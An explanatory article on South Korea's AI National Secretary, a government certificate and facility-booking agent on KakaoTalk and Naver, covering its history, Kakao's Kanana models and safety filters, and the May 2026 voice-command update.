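# Voice commands in South Korea's AI National Secretary on KakaoTalk

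## Online certificates, KakaoTalk and the first National Secretary, up to 2025

The AI National Secretary is a pilot service that lets people in South Korea obtain official documents and book public facilities by asking in ordinary language. It opened in March 2026 in two versions, one inside KakaoTalk, the country's most popular messenger, and one on the web portal Naver. When Kakao (2026), the company that operates KakaoTalk, announced the launch, the service covered more than 100 types of certificate and over 1,200 facilities, including sports centres and meeting rooms. On 14 May 2026 Kakao announced that users of its version could now speak their requests as well as type them. Asia Economy's *Just Say 'Issue My Certificate'... Kakao Adds Voice Feature* gives the sample commands "Issue a resident registration certificate" and "Reserve a tennis court". Kakao also let users complete bookings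 in the chat window, instead of moving to another service for the last step, and added an icon for the AI National Secretary to KakaoTalk's "More" tab.

### The ministry and the messenger

Kakao's partner is the Ministry of the Interior and Safety. On the ministry's *Minister* page, Yun Hojung, the minister, describes its work as protecting people's lives and safety, advancing local autonomy and keeping the government running effectively. The ministry also leads the country's digital-government programme and operates the computer system behind resident registration, the national record of who lives where. It is therefore responsible for the data in the document that appears in nearly every demonstration of the AI National Secretary.

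KakaoTalk began as a messaging app in March 2010 and has since added payments, banking, taxi hailing and games. It had 49.677 million monthly active users in South Korea in the third quarter of 2026, about 209,000 more than a year earlier, according to 정 (2026), in *카카오, 3분기 매출 2조867억·영업익 2403억원*, a news report on the company's results. The resident register covers about 52 million people, according to 행정안전부's *주민등록인구현황*, the ministry's guide to its population statistics. The two figures are not directly comparable because the register leaves out foreign residents, some of whom surely use KakaoTalk. Still, the app is on almost every phone in the country, and a public service inside it needs no separate download.

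### Why people keep needing the same certificate

South Korean nationals register their address with their local authority, and the register does several jobs at once. Park (2020), in *주민등록법령 열람·교부 허용범위 체계 정비를 위한 법제 연구*, a study for the Korea Legislation Research Institute, describes it as a record of residence, a means of identifying individuals and a way of proving status or qualifications. Elsewhere a bank might ask for a passport and a recent utility bill. In South Korea it can ask for a resident registration certificate, which shows the registered address and the members of the household. (A related document, the extract, covers one person.)

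Borrowing money is a typical reason to need a certificate. When the ministry launched the AI National Secretary, it gave the example of a "Mr. A" who had to give a financial institution a copy of his registration, according to Asia Economy's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety Launches Pilot Service* (2026). Before the service existed, Mr. A would have gone to a community centre, the local government office that handles such paperwork, or logged in to a government website. In August 2026, 서울신문's *“대출 서류 떼줘” 한마디면 AI국민비서가 알아서 척척* (2026) reported praise from people who had used the service to collect documents for *jeonse* loans, which finance the large deposit that many South Korean tenants pay in place of monthly rent.

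Applicants for the certificate decide which details to include, and the right choice depends on who will receive the document. Because this was a nuisance, the ministry redesigned its self-service kiosks in January 2020. Jo reported in *Resident Registration Certificate and Extract Self-Service Issuance* that people had previously gone through the optional items one by one, but could now pick the document's purpose and leave the rest to the kiosk. The ministry put the new menu on more than 4,200 kiosks. A person who tells a phone to "issue my certificate" hasn't specified these details, so the user or the system still has to choose them.

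Under the Resident Registration Act, the person concerned and members of the same household may request the certificate. Outsiders may do so only on particular grounds, such as a public-interest reason, a lawsuit or a debt, so an office, kiosk or app has to establish who is asking before it releases anything. The legal analysis *주민등록정보의 제3자 제공범위에 관한 법제분석*, which the ministry's predecessor requested, examined the complaint that the exceptions for outsiders are too wide.

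### From paper to electronic certificates

For years the Ministry of the Interior and Safety worked to spare people visits to government offices. An early web portal, Minwon24, took applications and issued documents around the clock. Government24 is now the government's main website and app for these tasks. According to the ministry's *Korea's Digital Government Exhibition Hall*, people can use it to apply for about 1,300 services, follow the progress of an application and receive the result. The ministry also offers guidance on some 12,000 services from central government, local authorities and public institutions, so many that the right one can be hard to find.

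Someone who orders a certificate online and prints it at home must still carry, post or scan the paper. An electronic certificate is an official document issued as a digital file, which the holder can keep in an electronic wallet on a phone and submit online to the body that wants it. This makes the document easier to get and submit, but a landlord or small employer who cannot accept the electronic version will still ask for paper.

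The ministry also runs two schemes that can remove the need for a certificate. Under Administrative Information Sharing, government agencies look up one another's records, so applicants don't have to supply proof of information the state already holds. Under Public MyData, people can direct a public body to send their records to a third party. An assistant that issues certificates is useful for transactions these schemes do not yet cover, though there is a reasonable argument that requiring fewer certificates would be a better long-term solution than issuing them faster.

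Facility bookings go through a different system. Public bodies own sports courts, halls and meeting rooms that stand empty for part of the week, and people can find and reserve them on e-Share, a government platform known in Korean as GongyuNuri. Booking a tennis court poses a similar practical problem to obtaining an address record, because the user has to know which public website to look on.

### Proving identity, and what an agent adds

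A KakaoTalk account shows that someone controls a phone and a login, but it does not prove that they are the person named on the register with enough certainty to release an address record. Services therefore add an authentication step. South Korean officials call the common form "simple authentication", and slides in the World Bank's *Innovation for Intelligent Public Services*, a presentation of the government's earlier assistant, show the steps. The user opens the service, selects one of several authentication providers and enters some personal details. They then complete the provider's check, usually by approving a request on the phone with a PIN or fingerprint, and return to the service. In effect, the public body relies on a company that has already linked that phone to a verified person. Mobile ID, which the ministry also promotes, is a separate digital identity document that people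 can use in person or online.

Users must still authenticate when they speak a request instead of typing it, because a voice command only specifies what they want, and the issuing system needs the authentication to check whether they are entitled to it.

An ordinary chatbot, asked how to get a certificate, replies with instructions or a link. An AI agent uses a language model, software that can interpret and produce ordinary sentences, to work out what the person wants, and then operates other systems to get it done. For a certificate, the agent identifies the document, starts the authentication, passes the request to the issuing system and returns the result. Kim Se-ung, a Kakao vice president, made the same distinction in an interview with 정 (2026), in *카카오 "톡하면 AI가 임무 완수하는 완결형 추구"*. In Kim's example, a notification service would only tell an elderly person about a public benefit they were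 entitled to, while an agent should explain the benefit, apply for it and follow the application until the person receives the money. Kim was describing what Kakao hoped to build for a separate government project, so the example is more useful as a definition than as evidence of what the company's agents could do.

### Seoul's chatbot and the 2020 agreement

On 1 February 2020 the city of Seoul opened a chatbot on KakaoTalk called Seoul Talk. Residents added its channel to their list of friends, then typed a question or chose from a menu. According to the Seoul Metropolitan Government, the chatbot could answer questions on about 500 types of administrative information and handle 54 types of on-the-spot complaint or report, such as illegal parking. It also took reservations for football pitches and conference rooms. This made it a direct, city-level forerunner of the AI National Secretary's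 booking service.

Seoul Talk's main purpose was to relieve the city's 120 helpline. By April 2022 it had 303,208 subscribers and handled 28.5% of all 120 consultations. The pandemic contributed to its use, and the city put COVID-19 matters such as tests, vaccine bookings and home treatment at 40% of inquiries. People who needed more than the chatbot could offer could switch to a live chat with staff. The figures are the city's own and count conversations rather than problems solved, but they suggest that many residents would use a messenger to ask a public body a routine question when the alternative was a telephone queue.

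Lee's *Apply for Community Center Courses via KakaoTalk* reported on 16 June 2020 that the ministry and Kakao would sign a national agreement the next day at Kakao's office in Pangyo, a technology district south of Seoul. They planned to start by letting residents apply through KakaoTalk for community centres' cultural and vocational courses before the end of the year. They also expected to add reservations for public car parks, district-office auditoriums and meeting rooms. The government would open its course and booking information through APIs, which let one program request data or actions from another, and Kakao would use them to build the service.

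The next step, planned for 2021, was to let people use KakaoTalk to apply for and receive electronic documents, including the resident registration certificate, and to receive and pay taxes and fines. The plan therefore included the two central tasks of the AI National Secretary, certificates and facility bookings, almost six years before the service opened. The 2020 announcement mentioned artificial intelligence only as one of several Kakao capabilities that might be useful later. Nobody was yet proposing that users could state a request in a sentence and have software carry it out.

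### The National Secretary, a service for notices

In 2021 the ministry launched the National Secretary, a service that contacts people before they ask. The ministry signed an agreement with Naver, Kakao and Viva Republica, the operator of the finance app Toss, on 10 March, as Lim reported at the time in *Ministry of the Interior and Safety-Naver-Kakao-Viva Republica 'National Secretary Business Agreement'*. The service opened on 29 March. English-language texts sometimes call it the Virtual Assistant Service for the Public, or GoodPy, a rendering of Guppi, the name of its mascot and KakaoTalk channel.

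The service initially covered seven types of information, including driving-licence renewals, scholarship applications and traffic fines, and users could also pay the fines through it. The pandemic strongly influenced the timing of the launch. Vaccination of people aged 75 and over was to start on 1 April, and Lim, in *Ministry of the Interior and Safety's 'Gukminbiseo' Also Provides COVID-19 Vaccination Appointment*, described the plan to send appointment details through the new service.

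In a presentation hosted by the World Bank, ministry officials said that people had trouble finding the right government system by themselves, that barriers kept public organisations from sharing data and services, and that the public sector failed to use the private apps people already had on their phones. They also complained that agencies had built their own chatbots of poor quality, and that a person with questions on two subjects might need two different bots.

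The remedy for notices was to relay them through the National Secretary. People chose an app and signed up in it for the notices they wanted. The National Secretary's system stored those choices and forwarded them to the responsible agencies. When an agency had something to tell a person, it generated the notice and sent it to the National Secretary, which passed it to the chosen app. A record of delivery then went back along the same route. Of the ten types of notice in the presentation, only the two on traffic penalties and fines involved anything beyond the notice itself.

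The ministry built a shared chatbot engine to answer questions. The engine interpreted each inquiry and looked for the answer in one of several stores of information, on subjects including customs, cybercrime, recreational forests, civil-service pensions and the sharing of public resources, the field that e-Share covers. It could also pass a question to a chatbot that another organisation had already built. The World Bank's *Public service information at your fingertips*, a blog post that a ministry official co-wrote, mentions an early voice feature, which offered AI voice consultation to people who needed information on matters such as getting a resident registration certificate. People could use it to ask about the certificate but not to obtain one.

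The ministry had aimed for a million subscriptions by the end of 2021, but by February 2022 the service had 14.16 million and had sent 32.2 million notices. The officials attributed this success to the government's response to the pandemic, and the timing supports this. Subscriptions had already reached 11.4 million in September 2021, when the service began sending notices about COVID-19 relief payments. People had a strong but temporary reason to sign up, and after eleven months the service had sent fewer than two and a half notices per subscription. The blog post is less reliable on this subject, since it credits the service with helping 44 million people arrange 370 million vaccination appointments, or more than eight each.

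The breakdown by app is more surprising, given how many people use KakaoTalk:

| Where people subscribed, at the time of the relief-payment notices | Subscribers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Toss | 7.41 million | 58% |
| KakaoTalk | 3.32 million | 26% |
| Naver | 1.80 million | 14% |
| Text message | 0.21 million | 2% |

Toss is a finance app, and these notices were about money, which may explain much of the gap. Even so, the gap is a reason not to use the size of KakaoTalk's audience to predict how many people will use a public service inside it.

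The service expanded more slowly than the ministry had hoped. At the launch, the ministry had spoken of adding 30 services by the end of 2021, but it finished that year with ten types of notice and eleven subjects of consultation. The number of notice types rose to 23 by May 2022, when Asia Economy reported that two banks and two card companies were about to join the original three apps. Fourteen more services followed in December 2023.

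By November 2026, the National Secretary offered 130 types of notice through 21 apps and its cumulative membership had passed 19 million, according to *1900만 명 쓰는 국민비서…생활밀착형 행정 알림 19종 확대* (한, 2026). The ministry had added 19 types that year. These included warnings of food recalls, reminders to overseas shoppers that their personal customs codes were about to expire, and notices to parents about unpaid school fees.

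These 19 million people are members of the notice service, not users of the AI National Secretary. The figure doesn't show how many people have asked an AI agent for a certificate, by voice or otherwise. It may well include people who signed up through Toss in 2021 to hear about a relief payment and have ignored the service since. The two services are easy to confuse because they have nearly the same name and, on KakaoTalk, use the same Guppi channel. The news report with the 19 million figure also carries a picture of Kakao's voice feature.

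### The October 2025 agreement

On 27 October 2025 the ministry signed a new agreement with Naver and Kakao at the government complex in central Seoul. According to Asia Economy's *Naver and Kakao Join Hands with Ministry of the Interior and Safety*, the plan was to connect public services to the companies' own AI agents. Naver would use its HyperCLOVA X model and Kakao its Kanana family of models. The pilot was to let people obtain and submit electronic certificates, and book idle public facilities through e-Share.

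As in 2020, the government would open its systems and the companies would supply the part that people see. Naver's chief executive, Choi Suyeon, said that the company already offered more than ten public services, including SRT high-speed train tickets and a check for unclaimed tax refunds, through the ministry's programme for opening such services to private apps. The 2025 plan added a language model between the user and the government system. With a conventional online service, users have to know which service to open and which form to fill in. Under the plan, they would describe what they wanted, and Kakao's model would interpret the request and help to carry it out. Yun, the minister, spoke of public services that anyone could reach "with just a word", though the agreement covered conversation in general and the first KakaoTalk version would take typed requests only.

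The division of labour also gave the companies a larger role than they had in the notice service, where an app delivered messages that an agency had written. An agent has to decide what a person means, and a wrong guess can produce the wrong document or an unwanted booking. The partners expected to have a pilot running before the end of 2025, but it opened on 9 March 2026.

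## The March 2026 pilot and how it carries out a request

The ministry opened the pilot on 9 March 2026 with a ceremony in Pangyo, where Yun and Naver's Choi Suyeon demonstrated the Naver version. About 150 members of the public attended, according to Asia Economy. Kakao announced its version the next day, so some accounts give 10 March as the launch date.

Both versions started with the same two functions and the same figures, though the ministry put the certificates at "around 100" types and Kakao at more than 100. The figures probably match because both companies were connecting to the same government systems, so they probably reflect what the ministry had opened more than what either company's AI could do. The ministry could have opened more, since its certificate system could issue 435 types of document electronically as of 2024, according to Smart City Korea's *전자증명서 발급 유통 시스템 Digital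 Government Certificate Management System* (2023), a government technology guide whose figures run to 2024. By that count, the pilot covered roughly a quarter of the certificates already available electronically.

### The Naver and KakaoTalk versions

Naver built its version on HyperCLOVA X, as planned. According to Lee, a reporter for the technology newspaper DigitalToday, users open the launch version from the "My" tab of the Naver app or from a banner in the search results of Naver Place, a directory of local businesses and venues. When someone asks for a certificate, the service identifies the document, checks what information the issuing system needs and can send the result directly to a recipient that has registered in advance, such as a bank. Users can also ask how two certificates differ or what one costs, and Naver's AI Briefing feature answers and cites its sources.

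For facility bookings, Naver connected e-Share to Naver Place. Users could search for a venue, check available dates and fees, send a request, and later change or cancel it. After a booking, the service recommends nearby restaurants using Place's reviews and location data. These recommendations may be one reason a company would want to host a public service, since someone who books a tennis court may go on to use its commercial listings.

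Naver began issuing 17 types of certificates through the government's electronic wallet in April 2022, including the resident registration certificate, Kang reported at the time in *Get Online Certificates and Submit Offline with Just the Naver App*. People could therefore already obtain a certificate in a private app and send it to a bank four years before the pilot. The AI National Secretary offered many more documents and a different way to ask for them. Naver also planned to connect the service to AI Tab, a conversational search tool that it opened to all users on 26 June 2026, according to Lee (2026) in *AI Search with a Single Click in the Naver Search Bar*.

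Users add the Guppi channel on KakaoTalk and type their request into the chat. Kakao said the service would tell people whether they could get a document, guide them through authentication and issue it. It also said users could search for and reserve facilities in a single step, but until the May update they had to finish the booking on another service. Kakao already planned to add a voice interface and KTX and SRT train ticket sales.

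The ministry was also developing AI Government24, a separate project that is easy to confuse with the AI National Secretary. AI Government24 lets people describe a need in everyday language, then explains the procedure and required documents and links to the right application page. DigitalToday reported that the ministry was connecting it to the services of 325 organisations. The AI National Secretary handles a far narrower range of services but is supposed to complete the request itself.

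### Kanana, the language model

In the KakaoTalk version, Kanana handles ordinary sentences. When a user asks for a certificate, it has to turn the sentence into the name of a document and the details needed to request it.

*Kanana* (2025), a technical report by Kakao's Kanana LLM Team, describes the original models. They work in Korean and English and range from 2.1 billion to 32.5 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. The team wanted strong Korean performance with less computing than other models of similar size, so it filtered the training text for quality and trained the models in stages. It made larger models by adding layers to trained smaller ones (depth up-scaling). It made smaller models by cutting parts out of a large one (pruning) and training the result to reproduce the larger model's outputs (distillation). The team reported better results than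 comparable models in Korean and competitive results in English, and released the 2.1-billion-parameter versions publicly.

The report also covers function calling, which matters more for this service than general fluency does. A developer gives the model a list of functions that other software can perform and the details each one needs. Suppose a user types, "I need proof of my address for the bank." The model can output a structured instruction, in effect "issue certificate, type: resident registration", which conventional software checks and carries out. The model needs no direct access to the resident register, and the software can reject an instruction that is incomplete or names a document outside the permitted list. Function calling fits Kakao's description of the AI National Secretary well, but its use in the service is an inference from the company's published research, since Kakao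 did not describe the service's internal instructions at launch.

Kakao has released newer generations of Kanana since the technical report. At its developer conference in September 2025, Kakao (2025) said that it had released Kanana-1.5, which was better at mathematics and coding than the original models, and was working on Kanana-2. One of the new models, Kanana-2-30b-a3b, has a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only part of the network at any moment. Its name suggests, by the usual convention, that it has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion at a time, which makes it cheaper and faster to run than a conventional model of the same size. It also uses multi-head latent attention, which compresses the information it keeps about earlier text so that it can handle long inputs efficiently.

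Kakao wanted Kanana-2 to follow complex instructions with several steps, use outside tools skilfully and base its answers on facts. These abilities would suit a public-service agent, but they were development targets that Kakao presented six months before the pilot opened.

In its launch announcement, Kakao said that the AI National Secretary uses its Kanana family of models, but did not give a version or size. The model may be Kanana-2. It could also be Kanana-1.5, which had already gone through Kakao's internal risk assessment by July 2025, with the results published on the company's website. Asia Economy reported that Naver and Kakao had both optimised their models for public services, so the service's model may differ from any that Kakao has released. A test score for a particular Kanana model is therefore weak evidence of how often the AI National Secretary picks the right certificate.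 A direct test would give it several thousand real requests, including vague ones, and count the errors.

### Kanana Safeguard, the filter

Kakao runs a separate "guardrail" model, Kanana Safeguard, to screen for harmful content. It classifies the text of a conversation as safe or unsafe, and the surrounding software can then block an unsafe message. According to Kakao's technical account, the guardrail checks and filters the AI's responses in real time.

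The name covers both a series of models and one member of it. Kakao released three as open source in May 2025, and Financial News' *Kanana AI Guardrail Model Open Source* sets out their tasks:

| Model | What it detects |
|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | Hate, harassment and sexual content, in the user's messages or the AI's responses |
| Kanana Safeguard-Siren | Requests that need legal caution, such as those involving personal information or intellectual property |
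| Kanana Safeguard-Prompt | Attempts to attack or manipulate the AI through the wording of a request |

Kakao built several models because the risks differ in kind. A model that is good at detecting sexual content may be poor at detecting attempts to manipulate the system.

The best published score belongs to the general harm model. It achieved an F1 score of 0.946 on Kakao's internal Korean test, ahead of Meta's LlamaGuard3 8B, Google's ShieldGemma 9B and OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Featherless AI's *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a hosting company's summary of the model. F1 combines two measures. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are really harmful, and recall is the share of harmful messages that the model flags. With precision *P* and recall *R*,

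F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*),

so a model needs to do well on both to score highly.

The 0.946 score is less informative about a certificate service, where nearly every message is harmless and the main problem is likely to be false alarms. As an illustration, if half of Kakao's test examples were harmful and precision and recall were equal, the model would have flagged about 5% of the harmless examples. It should flag ordinary certificate requests much less often, because a good safety test includes harmless examples chosen to look suspicious. But the score can't show how often it would flag them, and Kakao's test was not designed to measure that.

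Featherless AI also says that the model can produce false positives in specific domains, recognises only its predefined categories of risk and doesn't take account of earlier turns in a conversation. Missing earlier turns could matter if a user asks for a certificate in one message and adds in the next that it is for someone else.

Siren, the model for legal risks, poses a more difficult problem because its categories include requests for personal information, which makes up most of a resident registration certificate. If Kakao applied Siren without adjustment, it might flag the requests that the service is meant to fulfil. Kakao could avoid this by leaving Siren out, tuning it or exempting recognised certificate requests. At launch, Kakao said only that it had applied "Kanana Safeguard", which could mean the single model or the series. In June 2026, Lee (2026), in *Kakao to Unveil KakaoTalk-Based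 ‘AI National Secretary’ at Public AI Expo*, reported that the guardrail in the AI National Secretary detects both harmful content and risky requests, which suggests that it covers more than offensive language.

Kanana Safeguard is a general-purpose guardrail, and Kakao (2026) said in June that it had already deployed it across its main AI services. None of the published categories covers administrative mistakes. If the service issues an extract when the user wanted the full certificate, nothing in the conversation is hateful, illegal or manipulative, so the filter has nothing to flag. Users have to catch that kind of error by reading the document, unless the service asks them to confirm the choice first.

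### AI Agent Builder and the connections to government

Kakao assembled the service with AI Agent Builder, an in-house tool for configuring agents. The company has published less about this tool than about its models. Such tools generally let developers write an agent's instructions, choose the functions it may call and set what happens when a call fails. If Kakao's works the same way, developers set much of the AI National Secretary's behavior in this configuration rather than in Kanana itself. They could, for example, require confirmation before every booking without retraining the model.

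The service also needs a link to the government's computers. In October 2025, Kakao planned to connect the APIs of public institutions to its AI technology and to use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to create agents for public services and other fields, according to Asia Economy's *'AI National Secretary' to Launch on KakaoTalk*. Kakao (2025) described MCP in November as a standard for how AI models interact with outside data and tools. An API is specific to one system, so a developer who connects a model to ten systems may have to write ten different connectors. MCP gives those connectors a common format.

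Kakao had demonstrated this approach on its consumer services. In an example from September 2025, a user of ChatGPT for KakaoTalk types "Send a message to my parents", and the AI calls a KakaoTalk tool that sends the message. When the user asks for "the songs trending now", the AI calls a tool from the music service Melon. Kakao promoted these tools partly by saying that people would not have to log in again for each one. A user requesting a certificate, however, still has to go through a separate identity check.

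It is less certain that the finished pilot uses MCP. Kakao included the protocol in its October plan but didn't mention it in the March announcement. The connection to e-Share is more certain, since Kakao named the platform at launch. For certificates, Lee wrote in the launch report that Naver connected to the ministry's electronic certificate system, but said only that the KakaoTalk version issues an electronic certificate after authentication. Kakao almost certainly uses the same system, because the ministry was offering the same set of documents to both companies and had no obvious reason to build a second route.

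The ministry said it had strengthened the security of the AI agents in consultation with the National Intelligence Service, which also helps protect government computer systems. It gave no details of the measures. It also planned an intermediary platform to let more private AI companies take part, so that Naver and Kakao would not remain the only providers.

### From a typed sentence to a certificate

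Kakao gives "Please issue a resident registration certificate" as an example of a request. The table shows what probably happens next and how good the evidence is for each step in the KakaoTalk version.

| Step | What performs it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising the request | Kanana | Documented by Kakao |
| Choosing what the certificate includes | Kanana, or a menu in the chat | Inferred |
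| Advising on eligibility | The AI agent | Documented, but not how it produces the advice |
| Authentication | A fixed identity check that the user completes | Documented |
| Issue | The ministry's certificate system | Documented for Naver, inferred for KakaoTalk |
| Storage | The electronic wallet | Documented for the government system, shown on KakaoTalk in June 2026 |
| Submission and checking | The wallet and the receiving body | Documented for the government system, submission shown on KakaoTalk in June 2026 |

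**Recognising the request.** Kakao's sample sentence is easy to interpret because it names the document. Users could still confuse the certificate (*deungbon*) with the extract (*chobon*), since the names are similar and people often need to check which one a bank wants. Other requests are less specific, such as the one for "loan papers" in the headline of 서울신문's August 2026 report on the Naver version. Lenders set their own requirements, and one loan may need several documents, so the service must either have the lender's requirements or ask the user. A language model offers the most over a menu of 100 certificates when requests are this vague, but it also has the most room for error with them.

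An agent could choose which optional details to include on the certificate based on its purpose, as the kiosks Jo described do. It could ask who will receive the certificate, or infer this from a phrase such as "for the bank". Kakao's example skips this step, so the service may apply a default or show a conventional form. A certificate with more detail than a bank needs could give it information about everyone in the user's household.

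Kakao said the service tells users whether they can obtain the document. This should be simple to determine when users want their own certificate. It is harder when they want the certificate of a parent who lives elsewhere or of a former tenant who owes them money.

The model could write this advice, perhaps after looking up the rules, or Kakao's software could display a fixed text for each certificate. Fixed text is less flexible but more predictable. Sangho Lee, who leads Kakao's work on AI quality and safety, acknowledged in September 2025 that language models can lose information in training and then produce false statements. Wrongly telling a user that they are eligible should do little harm, because the later checks would still stop an unauthorised request. It is harder to detect when a user is wrongly told that they are ineligible, because they may give up and the certificate system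 would have no record of a failed application.

**Authentication.** The user now moves from free conversation to a fixed procedure, in which they prove their identity once and the system accepts or rejects the proof. In October 2025 Kakao promised access without a separate app or a login, which is true only in that users don't have to sign in to the Government24 website. They still have to authenticate. Kanana may start this process, but letting a language model decide whether someone is who they claim to be would be a serious design error, and nothing in Kakao's description suggests that Kanana does this.

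After authentication, the request goes to the ministry's certificate system, which issues the electronic document. If the KakaoTalk version follows the established procedure, the address and names on the certificate come from the resident register, not from Kanana. So the model might hallucinate and request the wrong document, but it should not be able to put an invented address on a genuine one.

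The certificate then goes into the user's electronic wallet. Smart City Korea describes encryption, access controls and access logs for the document store. The government also uses a blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter without detection, to prevent forgery and confirm that a certificate is the original. These protections belong to the certificate system and predate the AI National Secretary. Encrypting the wallet does not protect what a user has typed to the agent, because the chat history is a separate record.

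**Submission and checking.** The user can send the certificate from the wallet to the body that asked for it. Kakao and the ministry had included submission in their October 2025 plan, but Kakao's example in March ended when the document was issued. By June, visitors to Kakao's stand at a public-sector AI exhibition could use a touchscreen to go through the whole sequence, including submitting to a government agency and viewing the certificates in their wallet. This is good evidence that the steps were connected, but it doesn't establish that a user could type "send it to my bank" and have Kanana select the right recipient.

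The receiving body can check electronically that the certificate is authentic. Checking a paper certificate takes staff more time and effort (Smart City Korea, 2024). The bank does the same work whether the customer typed a sentence to Kanana or found the certificate through a menu, because it receives the same government document.

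## The May 2026 update: voice commands and bookings completed in the chat

Kakao had promised a voice interface at the March launch and delivered one about two months later. The update to the KakaoTalk version, announced on 14 May 2026, let users speak their requests, finish a facility booking in the chat window, and open the service from an icon in the app's "More" tab. Users can still type their requests, DigitalToday reported. The update did not include the KTX and SRT train tickets that Kakao had also promised in March.

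Yoo Yongha, who leads Kakao's AI Connect team, described the update as a move from text to voice and "from guidance to execution". "Execution" must refer mainly to the bookings, because the service could already issue certificates in March.

### The ministry's account and the unchanged totals

News reports on 14 May quoted Kakao and nobody from the ministry, although Asia Business Daily's *Just Say 'Issue My Certificate'* credited both partners with the update. A fuller account of the ministry's part appeared on 17 September in ZDNet Korea's *국민연금도 카톡으로 묻고 신청한다* (2026), a report on new pension services the ministry announced that day. It states that the ministry had added speech recognition to Kakao's version in May so that people could use public services without typing. The article's picture of the voice screen is credited to the ministry and filed under 14 May, so the ministry probably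 publicised the update that day.

The reports from May mention no new certificates or facilities. The totals of about 100 certificates and 1,200 facilities date from March, and 서울신문 in August and ZDNet Korea in September still gave the same figures. Voice commands therefore gave people a new way to request the same certificates and book the same facilities.

The wording of news coverage can make it easy to date the voice function two months too early. Asia Economy used the words "Just Say" in its headline about the March launch and described Mr. A as "telling" the assistant to issue his certificate. On KakaoTalk at that time, he would have had to type the request.

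### Finishing a booking in the chat

Kakao's two accounts of facility bookings are hard to reconcile. In March, it promised search and reservation in one step, but in May it said users had previously had to complete bookings on a separate service.

The March wording may have meant that the chat found a suitable facility and then opened the right booking page, which would save the user a second search. The May account is a more believable description of the original service because it is more specific and companies don't often volunteer that a product did less than they first suggested. Admitting this does, however, make an upgrade sound better. DigitalToday called the other service "external". It was probably the e-Share website, but the reports don't name it.

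Kakao's software only has to read information from e-Share to search for a court, but to book one it has to send the venue, the time and the user's details. The e-Share system then has to record the booking or report that somebody else has just taken the slot, and the chat has to show the user clearly whether they have a court.

Lee reported in March that Naver's version already let users change and cancel bookings. Kakao's May announcement covered only the steps from search to booking, so its users may still have had to make changes and cancellations elsewhere.

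The old arrangement had one advantage, which was that a conventional booking page normally shows the venue, date and time again before the user confirms. When Kakao moved that step into the chat, it became responsible for showing those details itself. Voice commands, which it introduced the same day, create new ways to get the details wrong.

The icon in the "More" tab is a smaller change that helps people who want to avoid typing. Users previously had to add the Guppi channel before making a request, and the usual way to find a KakaoTalk channel is to type its name into a search box. With the icon, they can open the service in a few taps.

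### How software can process a spoken request

Most voice services begin by converting speech to text. A speech recogniser divides the recording into very short slices, estimates which sounds or word fragments each slice contains, and chooses the most probable sequence of words based on what it has learned about the language. In the AI National Secretary, the existing agent could receive the resulting text as it would a typed message, and Kanana could turn it into an instruction.

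Korean companies were using this design well before 2026. *우리카드 고객센터에 'AI 음성봇' 제공* (LG, April 2023) describes a telephone bot that LG's subsidiary LG Uplus had supplied to Woori Card, a credit-card company. The bot combined speech recognition, language processing and speech synthesis, and customers could use it to check a payment, adjust a spending limit or change a password. It passed other requests to a menu or a human adviser. The bot had to answer aloud because a telephone call has no screen, whereas a service inside a messenger can reply in text and leave out speech synthesis.

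The weakness of this design is that the agent usually receives only the transcript. If the recogniser can't distinguish "three" from "four", it still has to output one of them, and nothing in the transcript marks the word as doubtful. Developers can reduce the problem by also passing the agent the recogniser's confidence scores or alternative transcriptions, so that it can ask the user again when a word is uncertain.

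They can also show the user the transcript. *Development of a Voice-Based Conversational Kiosk* (Ah, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes an ordering kiosk, intended partly for older customers, that displays the conversation as text so customers can check what it has recognised.

The other option is a model that takes audio directly. Software converts the sound into numerical units, which the model processes much as it processes pieces of text, without a written transcript. Such a model can use tone and hesitation, which a transcript leaves out. However, developers still need a transcript if they want to display a request, keep a record of it or screen it with a text filter.

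Reports of the May update don't specify which method the AI National Secretary uses. Transcription is more likely, because the agent already accepted typed sentences and Kakao could have added a speech recogniser without changing the rest. Kanana Safeguard, which DigitalToday listed as part of the service in May, also classifies text. ZDNet Korea's phrase "speech recognition" fits transcription too, but is weak evidence because reporters use the term loosely.

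Kakao's Kanana-o model works with audio. Lee (2026), in *Fluent in Gyeongsang and Jeolla Dialects… Kakao Unveils “Kanana-O” Voice Technology*, reported in August that users could adjust its tone, speed and emotion with ordinary instructions. Kakao had also built its own speech tokenizer, which converts sound into units for the model, and reported better results than OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini-tts on a Korean benchmark.

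These results concern how well Kanana-o speaks, so they are a poor basis for judging the AI National Secretary. A model that can imitate a Gyeongsang accent may not understand a person who has one. Kakao also announced the results almost three months after the voice update and did not present Kanana-o as part of the public service.

Many KakaoTalk users could probably have spoken their requests before May, because the standard keyboards on iPhones and most Android phones include dictation. A user could have dictated "Issue a resident registration certificate" in March and pressed send. The update made voice part of the service itself, which should help people who have never noticed the microphone on their keyboard, but it may have saved others only a tap or two.

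### Asking for a tennis court

Kakao's sample command, "Reserve a tennis court", starts a booking, but the agent still needs a place, a date and a time. It may also need the session length and the user's contact details. It can ask for these one at a time, or the user can give most of them at once.

Suppose that a user says in early June 2026, "Reserve a tennis court in Gwangju at three on the 20th." All three details could go wrong, even if the software recognises the rest of the sentence perfectly:

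| Detail | Possible mistake | What would reveal it before booking |
|---|---|---|
| Place | South Korea has a large city called Gwangju in the south-west and a smaller one near Seoul | The venue's full address |
| Date | "The 20th" and the number 21 sound the same in Korean (*isibil*), so the transcript may contain the wrong one | The day of the week, since 20 June is a Saturday and 21 June a Sunday |
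| Time | "Three o'clock" (*se si*) and "four o'clock" (*ne si*) differ by one consonant | The start time, if the user reads it carefully |

The two Gwangjus have identical names in writing too, so a typed request would be just as ambiguous, and the agent would have to ask or use the phone's location. Voice does introduce the ambiguity about the date, because someone typing would normally write "20".

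Other words matter much less. If the recogniser garbles "please", the agent can still make the right booking. This is a limitation of word error rate, the usual measure of speech recognition. With *S* wrong words, *D* missing words and *I* extra words in a passage of *N* words,

word error rate = (*S* + *D* + *I*) / *N*.

The measure counts an error in "please" the same as an error in "three", although only the second would lead to a tennis court booking at the wrong time. For bookings, a more useful measure would be how often the service gets every essential detail right.

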